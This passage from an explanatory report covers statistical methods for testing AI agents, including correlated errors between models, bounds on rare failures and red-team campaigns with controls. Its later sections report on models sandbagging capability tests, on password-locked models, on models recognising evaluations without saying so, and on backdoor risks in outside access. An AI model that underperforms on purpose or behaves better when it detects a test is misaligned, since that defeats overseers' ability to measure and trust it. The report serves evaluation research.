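share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the refund agent and a second model are each wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims, so the second model misses a tenth of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of claims, so the second model misses more than a third.

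Errors are often correlated across models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items. Zhang and colleagues would have expected only about 45 shared errors of any kind if the two models' errors had been independent.

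Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times the rate that pairwise correlations between the models would predict. The models may have given different wrong answers to those problems, but no vote among their answers could have produced a right one.

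Testers often choose a second model from another company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

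The best evidence in favour of a second model comes from Tan and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. These are older models, and the two samples had to meet a strict definition, so this doesn't contradict the higher overlaps elsewhere. The researchers also had a second model read the first one's answers and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. For one small model's self-consistent errors, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a classifier that used the small model's own activity. An outside tester could do this with a downloaded model and only black-box access to the system under test, but would need some graded answers to train the classifier.

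Shared errors also affect graders. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted the mistakes they shared with it as correct answers.

### Variety that does no harm

The minimum error rate applies only when there is one correct answer. If a passenger asks the agent to suggest a hotel near the airport, ten different suggestions could all be good.

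*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much uncertainty estimates worsen when a question has several correct answers. The researchers wrote 539 questions with one correct answer and a matching version of each with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty on five models and scored how well each method ranked answers by quality, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. All 16 methods did worse on the questions with several correct answers. The score for semantic entropy, for example, fell from 0.589 to 0.429.

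Answers can also differ in precision without conflicting. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second but not vice versa, so semantic entropy puts them in different groups even though both may be true.

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. *Why Don't You Know?* also removed key details from each question so that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. This lowered the uncertainty estimates. If a passenger with two bookings asks for "my refund", the agent might choose the same booking every time, and its consistency would hide that it should have asked which one.

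### Reporting without an answer key

Suppose the tester sends 300 claims to the refund agent, ten times each. The agent makes the same decision every time on 240 of them. On the other 60, an average of 25% of runs differ from the majority. If each claim has one correct decision, the tester can report that at least 5% of all runs were wrong (60 × 0.25 / 300). The tester can also report that for a fifth of the claims, passengers with identical cases can get different decisions. The airline may want to fix this even where its policy allows either decision.

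Unless somebody checks the decisions against the policy, the tester can't report that the other 95% of runs were right, or conclude from less varied answers that a new version of the agent makes fewer mistakes. The refunds manager should read the 60 split claims, because the 5% figure assumes that the majority was right every time.

The manager also has to read some of the consistent claims. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to estimate the error rate among consistent answers before relying on consistency in a new field, and publishing that rate next to the consistency score. If the manager reads a random 80 of the 240 consistent claims and finds four wrong decisions, the best estimate is that the agent gets 12 of the 240 wrong every time. That would add four percentage points to the error rate, although a sample of 80 leaves a wide margin of error.

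Checking whether repeated answers agree can still save work. In a simulation by Ding, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without making the majority answers less accurate. The airline's tester could stop early on claims where the answers agree and send the split ones to the manager first. But if the manager read only the split claims, nobody would find the 12 that the agent always gets wrong.

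## How much a test result proves about rare failures

Suppose the airline fixes the errors its tester found, and the new version of the refund agent passes all 520 new, independent test cases. It could still fail on the next one, but the tester can calculate how high the failure rate might be.

If the agent fails with probability p on each case, it passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound, the tester finds the p that makes this probability 5%:

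(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. For 520 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If one test had failed, the bound would be about 0.9%.

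An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass all 520 with probability 0.999^520, or 59%. Kaur calculates the chance of such a false pass for other failure rates and battery sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
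| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Testers need to run about 3,000 tests before an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

Comparing the failure rates of two versions of the agent takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. The tester needs 3,679 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has halved a 1% failure rate. With 520 cases for each version, the chance is only 23%.

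These figures apply only to the kinds of claims that the battery represents.

### How far a clean result should move belief

A tester rarely starts with no opinion, so Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change one. She compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p, because safety reports often claim to have halved a failure rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

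likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

The tester multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If p is 1%, 520 clean tests give a ratio of 0.073, so a tester who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the same tests give a ratio of 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 43%.

If a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, it takes 458 tests without a failure to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 46,049. The numbers are this large partly because a system with the lower rate also fails sometimes. Shifting the odds tenfold from a 1% failure rate toward no failures at all would take 230 tests without a failure.

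How far test results need to shift the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs a hundredfold shift. If an unsafe model fails at rate p and a safe one at half that rate, this takes 915 clean tests when p is 1% and 92,097 when p is 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 independent tests as a practical maximum. Even that many clean tests can't halve the odds if p is below about 0.0014%.

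One failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the rate in question. These are the effects on the odds of the higher rate after 520 tests, converted from Kaur's figures:

| Higher rate (p) | Failures expected at p | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | Divides odds by 13.7 | Divides odds by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | Divides odds by 3.7 | Divides odds by 1.8 |
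| 0.1% | 0.52 | Divides odds by 1.3 | Multiplies odds by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | Divides odds by 1.03 | Multiplies odds by 1.95 |

When p is 0.01%, a failure in 520 tests is unlikely under either hypothesis, so a clean result changes the odds little. One failure nearly doubles the odds in favor of the higher rate. It can't more than double them, because a failure is at most twice as likely under that rate.

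A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when p is about 0.13%. Kaur describes the clean result as outweighing a single failure above that rate, but above about 0.27% both results favour the lower rate, because one failure is fewer than the higher rate predicts. For example, if an airline feared five wrong payments in 520 tests, finding only one would be slightly reassuring.

### Controls and campaigns

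The same calculation works for an expert who spends a week attacking the refund agent. Let q₁ be the chance that the expert reports a failure if the agent is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. After n campaigns that find nothing:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

Kaur illustrates this with invented values. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean campaign divides the odds that the agent is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 tests to do the same at p = 0.1%. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the ratio is 1, so a clean campaign is no evidence. A successful campaign is no evidence either, because the expert would probably have succeeded against a safe agent too. q₀ could be this high if the expert has so many attempts that even a safe agent eventually fails, or if the grader often raises false alarms.

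A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, even five clean campaigns shift the odds less than one campaign of the first kind.

To estimate q₁, the tester needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The airline could make ten copies of the refund agent, delete the identity check from each, and give each copy to a different expert without saying what is wrong. If nobody finds the fault, a clean result on the real agent is very weak evidence that the fault is absent. If nine of the ten experts find it, the estimate of q₁ is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the faults in them.

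A control can also be misleading, because a deleted identity check may be easier to find than a subtle fault, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than the control did. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a system that everybody agrees is acceptable. A tester who can only put an upper limit on q₀ can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from a clean campaign.

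The n in the formula counts whole campaigns, so treating each message as a trial makes the bound far too low. A hundred independent tests with no failures put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but a single hundred-message campaign with no failures only puts an upper bound of 95% on the expert's chance of success. Five such campaigns lower that bound to 45%. These bounds don't account for the expert's skill, which is why a control adds so much.

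### Related test cases

Suppose the tester writes 50 refund cases, words each one in ten ways, and runs all 500. Because the wordings are near-duplicates, the results contain less information than 500 separate cases would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wordings per case and ρ is the correlation between results on the same case. The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 500 tests have an effective sample size of about 263.

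The correlation equals the share of total variance that lies between cases. For the mixed agent described earlier, which fails half the time on a fifth of cases, that share is 0.04 out of 0.09, or 0.44. The design effect is then 5, so 500 tests give as much information as 100 independent ones. For the predictable agent, whose result on a case never changes, ten wordings give no more information than one, so the effective sample size is 50.

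If all 500 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. Replacing 500 with 263 raises the bound to 1.1%, but Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each case has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound under that model is about 0.85%.

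A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no failures to be correlated. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier version of the agent or assume a high value to be safe. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, the bound is 5.8%. Even repeated runs in separate sessions may be related in ways that a tester can't see, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody can verify their independence through a closed endpoint.

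### Hierarchical models

When some tests do fail, a hierarchical model can estimate the overall failure rate and the differences between cases together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, demonstrate one kind, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form:

ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = β + uₜ

The agent's failure rate on case t is pₜ, β sets the rate for a typical case, and uₜ measures how much harder case t is than a typical one. The model assumes that uₜ follows a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width from the data. If β is −3, the agent fails 4.7% of the time on a typical case and 18% on a case with uₜ = 1.5. Because the model is fitted to all the cases at once, it doesn't estimate a 100% failure rate for a case that failed in both of its two runs.

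Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state whether they are estimating performance on the particular questions in a benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same cases can make the first estimate as precise as the tester likes, but the second stays uncertain because the tester might have picked unusually easy or hard cases. For the mixed agent on 50 cases, the standard error of the second estimate is 4.2 percentage points with one run per case and 3.0 with ten, and no number of repeat runs can bring it below 2.8.

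The choice can change a comparison between systems. The researchers analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not on the wider population. The mixed model gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. It also estimated how hard each question was, which can help a tester spot broken ones.

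Bayesian versions of these models add a prior, a statement of what values are plausible before the test, and can work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. But when a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is low by an amount that depends largely on the prior. Without a prior, the estimate of β goes to minus infinity.

### The limits of black-box testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined this problem for flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

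Fixing each failure as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not save the time engineers had hoped, because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

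They also worked out what a period without failures says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t₀ hours without one is one half. For example, after 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀ per hour, which agrees with the rule of three. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first, or strong evidence from another source.

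A developer's past successes are seldom enough to show that its next system will fail only rarely. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 91% after nine successes. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, so a tester who wants to be confident in the repaired version has to watch it run without failure for a long time again.

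Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The refund agent is more like this system than like a flight computer. To show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one wrong payment per million claims, the tester needs three million tests without a wrong payment. At ten seconds each, with 100 running at a time, these would take three and a half days.

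*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test software and the means of checking answers have become more important. In three million tests, a grader with a false positive rate of 0.5% would raise 15,000 false alarms. The airline also doesn't have three million realistic and independent fraud attempts to use as tests. Other writers had cited Littlewood and Strigini's earlier 1993 paper for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000, but the two researchers say they never claimed one. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

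### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A tester who has seen no failures may still be able to measure how close the system came to failing. Each request has its own probability of producing a bad output, even if a single run doesn't produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these probabilities for a small sample of requests and use the ten highest to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

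Suppose the tester estimates the probability of a wrong payment for each of 1,000 claims. The riskiest claim has a probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.1%. As powers of ten these are 10⁻² and 10⁻³, so going from the riskiest claim in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion:

| Number of claims | Exponent | Highest probability of a wrong payment |
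|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.59 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line through all ten points, after taking the logarithm of the probability twice. They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some missed badly. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

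Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so most of these forecasts used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which requires access to token probabilities. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, and both always came from the same population.

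*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the method's two assumptions, that the line stays straight beyond the sample and that the sample contains the riskiest kinds of request. If one prompt in a hundred million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a sample of a million will probably contain none, and the line will describe only ordinary prompts. Ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred of the dangerous kind.

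Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60. Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecasts become more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. An outside tester usually can't retrain the system under test. They also warn that a model trained this way may lower its risk score without becoming safer.

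Importance sampling avoids the extrapolation. The tester makes an unsafe copy of the model, which fails often, and weights each failure by how much less likely the original was to produce it. If the copy makes a wrong payment in 30% of runs, and is 3,000 times more likely than the original to produce each of those outputs, the original's failure rate is 0.3/3,000, or 0.01%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such copies by adjusting a model's internal activity, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but they needed the model's weights.

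Their results also show that an estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. They had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without attempting an attack. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. They forecast the highest risks among unseen requests quite accurately, but the test was easy because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random. Most of the "unseen" requests therefore probably had near-duplicates in the sample used for the forecast.

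Testers with access to token probabilities can estimate even lower failure rates. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured how safety training changed a model's token probabilities and used the difference to make failures more common. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that needed little compute and no labels, they estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000 for versions of one small model.

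A tester with only black-box access can look for failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, and make small changes to them, rejecting any change that reduces the severity below the current threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the threshold, the probability of a random prompt passing the fourth is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

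This works because an answer can be a bit too long or far too long, so the search can measure whether it is getting closer. It has no such measure for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a refund arrives. The random prompts are also artificial, built from the vocabulary of a second model, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes a related approach to benchmark questions. It reports that failures follow patterns, so a tester can learn from a few runs which inputs are prone to fail, test more of those, and reweight the results.

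### What a report has to state

Readers can't do any of these calculations unless the tester publishes the inputs. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model, which gave unusually exact figures. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced at least one response judged harmful. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But the rate per response is what matters to users, and the report didn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The number could be anything from 4 to 20. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of tests. None of the nine gave the correlation between related tests.

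Her template for reporting a clean result has 22 entries, most of which concern the counts or the strength of the test. The counts cover what the tester treats as one trial, how many trials there were, how many failed, and how strongly the trials were related. The entries on strength include how often the test detects a positive control and how often it flags an acceptable model. The tester should also set the smallest difference worth detecting before the tests begin, and describe how the test cases differ from real use.

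For the refund agent, the tester could report no wrong payments in 500 runs, using ten wordings of each of 50 cases drawn in the same proportions as last year's fraud records. Assuming a correlation of 0.1, based on the previous version, the failure rate on claims like these is below about 0.85% with 95% confidence. One expert campaign also found nothing, and similar campaigns had found a planted fault in nine of ten control copies.

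If the airline needs to know that the agent leaks passport details less than once in a million claims, the report should say that 500 clean runs can't show this. Kaur wants the tester to name any other evidence the airline is relying on, such as a payment system that gives the agent no access to passport numbers.

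## What outside tests can see compared with the developer's own

Suppose an expert attacks the refund agent for a week through its public endpoint and never gets a wrong payment. At least five explanations fit:

- The agent resists this kind of attack.
- The model gave in, but a filter stopped the payment.
- The expert lacked the skill or the time to find the weakness.
- The model recognised the test and behaved better than it would with real passengers.
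- The expert tested a different version from the one that passengers use.

The refusals look the same in every case, and most of the evidence that would tell the explanations apart belongs to somebody else:

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter stopped the payment | Reruns with the filter off, or the filter's logs | The airline |
| Too little skill or time | Attacks on copies with a planted fault, more days of testing, results of earlier attacks | The airline and the model's developer |
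| The model recognised the test | The model's written reasoning, its internal activity, or real conversations for comparison | Mostly the developer |
| Another version | Records of the model, system prompt and filters in use on each date | The airline and the developer |

No check shows directly that the agent resists attack. That explanation only becomes more likely as the tester rules out the others.

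### What each kind of access adds

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and testing time as separate things, because more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. Their black-box category includes a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to turn the filters on or off, and the chain of thought (a reasoning model's written working). A tester with all three can learn far more than a customer using the public endpoint, so the table below separates the two. The row on documents also draws on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to audit whole companies.

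| Access | What the tester gets | What it helps to settle | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Answers from the finished product | Whether a customer can cause a failure | Which part of the system prevented one |
| Black-box, with the developer's help | Filters off, no refusal training, chain of thought | Whether a filter or a refusal hid a capability | Anything the model doesn't write down |
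| Grey-box | Token probabilities, filter scores, fine-tuning | How close a refusal came to failing, and whether training brings out a hidden ability | Most internal activity |
| White-box | All internal activity, and the filters themselves | Possible signs of deception or of recognising a test | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Documents | System prompt, training-data summaries, internal test results, incident records, staff interviews | Whether the tester had the right version, and whether other results conflict | Faults that nobody at the company has looked for |

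Outside testers may get very little documentation from a developer. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With full transcripts of the internal tests, an outsider could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a careless test.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. The researchers consider this the peak of current practice. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

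Time is often outside testers' scarcest resource. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with that model, Apollo had three days with it and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the testers may end up describing a version that is never released.

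### Models that underperform on purpose

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a reassuring result means the model failed at something harmful. But a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest the AI Security Institute staged to see whether testers would notice sandbagging.

One team prepared five models. Two had learned to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that these models still had the ability being tested. The other three did not underperform in this way, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

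A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. The team classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model a sandbagger would have got two right. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models.

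Reading transcripts failed largely because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes did better, correctly identifying one sandbagger across many tests, but the honest models' odd behavior caused false positives.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. The team found the sandbagger it had missed but still got three of the five models wrong. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

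This is more encouraging for an outside tester than two out of five sounds. A tester who wants to know what a model can do can train it on an example and test it again, without having to prove that it was sandbagging. But this requires permission to fine-tune, and a tester with only an endpoint is left with the transcripts and prompts that failed in the contest.

The remedy might not work on every model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that hides its abilities to pursue a goal of its own. They also had only one team of testers and used tests with clear right answers.

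### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. The AUROC, which measures how well a model separates tests from real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5. In all three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

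These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which was not tested. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic. The model that wrote a transcript also affected the scores, explaining 11% of the variation. Every model tested rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models.

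Testers usually measure a model's unprompted awareness of being tested by having another model search its chain of thought for remarks about it. Such remarks can become rarer while awareness increases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

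The rate of such remarks also varies with the test. Apollo found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the high setting. According to Forkast, Apollo's earlier comparison found rates of 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo warned that the lower rate might only mean that the awareness was less visible.

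A test with no failures can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. With 500 independent runs and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. If the model's output mentions the test in 41.1% of runs, a cautious tester might count only the other 295, which raises the bound to 1.0%. But if the model recognised the test in all 500 runs without mentioning it, the results put no upper bound on its failure rate with real users. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in such a short test were not substantial evidence about its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment because its outputs so often referred to being in a test.

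Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the chain of thought of the model o3. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a tester can't correct for it with a figure from another study.

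White-box methods might reveal that a model knows it is being tested even when it doesn't write this down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. However, Donnelly and colleagues give a good reason to treat such figures cautiously. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign let them check detection methods against known cases of awareness, which earlier studies couldn't do. Ten probes and two other families of methods for reading internal activity all failed to predict the sign reliably.

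Their model mostly recognised exams. In one set-up, it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages and 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. The experiment is therefore a better guide to detecting whether a model has noticed an exam than whether it has noticed a safety test, though exams should be the easier case.

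### The case for deeper access, and the security objections

Apollo Research wants testers to assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It asks developers for three things:

- Testers should get at least the chain of thought, fine-tuning, internal activity, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.
- If a developer can suppress a model's awareness during tests by adjusting its internal activity, outsiders should be able to do the same.
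- Outsiders should have the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Apollo would benefit from these rules, but the demand for equal access has a strong scientific basis. When Anthropic suppressed awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, and outside testers can't check that result unless they can suppress awareness too. The argument for access to read internal activity is weaker, because the methods for reading it did badly in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment. Suppressing awareness at least produces a change in behaviour that testers can count, although the adjustment may affect more than awareness.

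Developers' main objection to outside access is security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to map the risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They rate access that lets testers change a model's internals as the riskiest kind. A malicious tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user of the model. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train a copy of the model on its answers.

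For each risk they list technical, procedural and contractual protections, including these:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves, no way to export data | Logged sessions, screened staff | Duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Misuse of jailbreaks | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time limits, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreement |
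| Accidental leaks | Secure handling environments | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen passwords | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual use | Check of the tester's own security |
| Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry | Termination checklist | Fixed end date |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where a tester can analyze a model without copying its weights. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar arrangement where the weights stay on the developer's servers and the tester sends analyses through a controlled interface. They think such measures can probably contain the risks, but the measures take up the developer's staff time. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

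Sharing a model with outsiders can lead to leaks. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Hurel and colleagues call their severity ratings indicative, and most of the incidents they cite didn't involve outside testers. Some protections can also weaken the test. If the developer logs every session, it can see the tester's private cases and could train the next model on them.

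### What only the developer has

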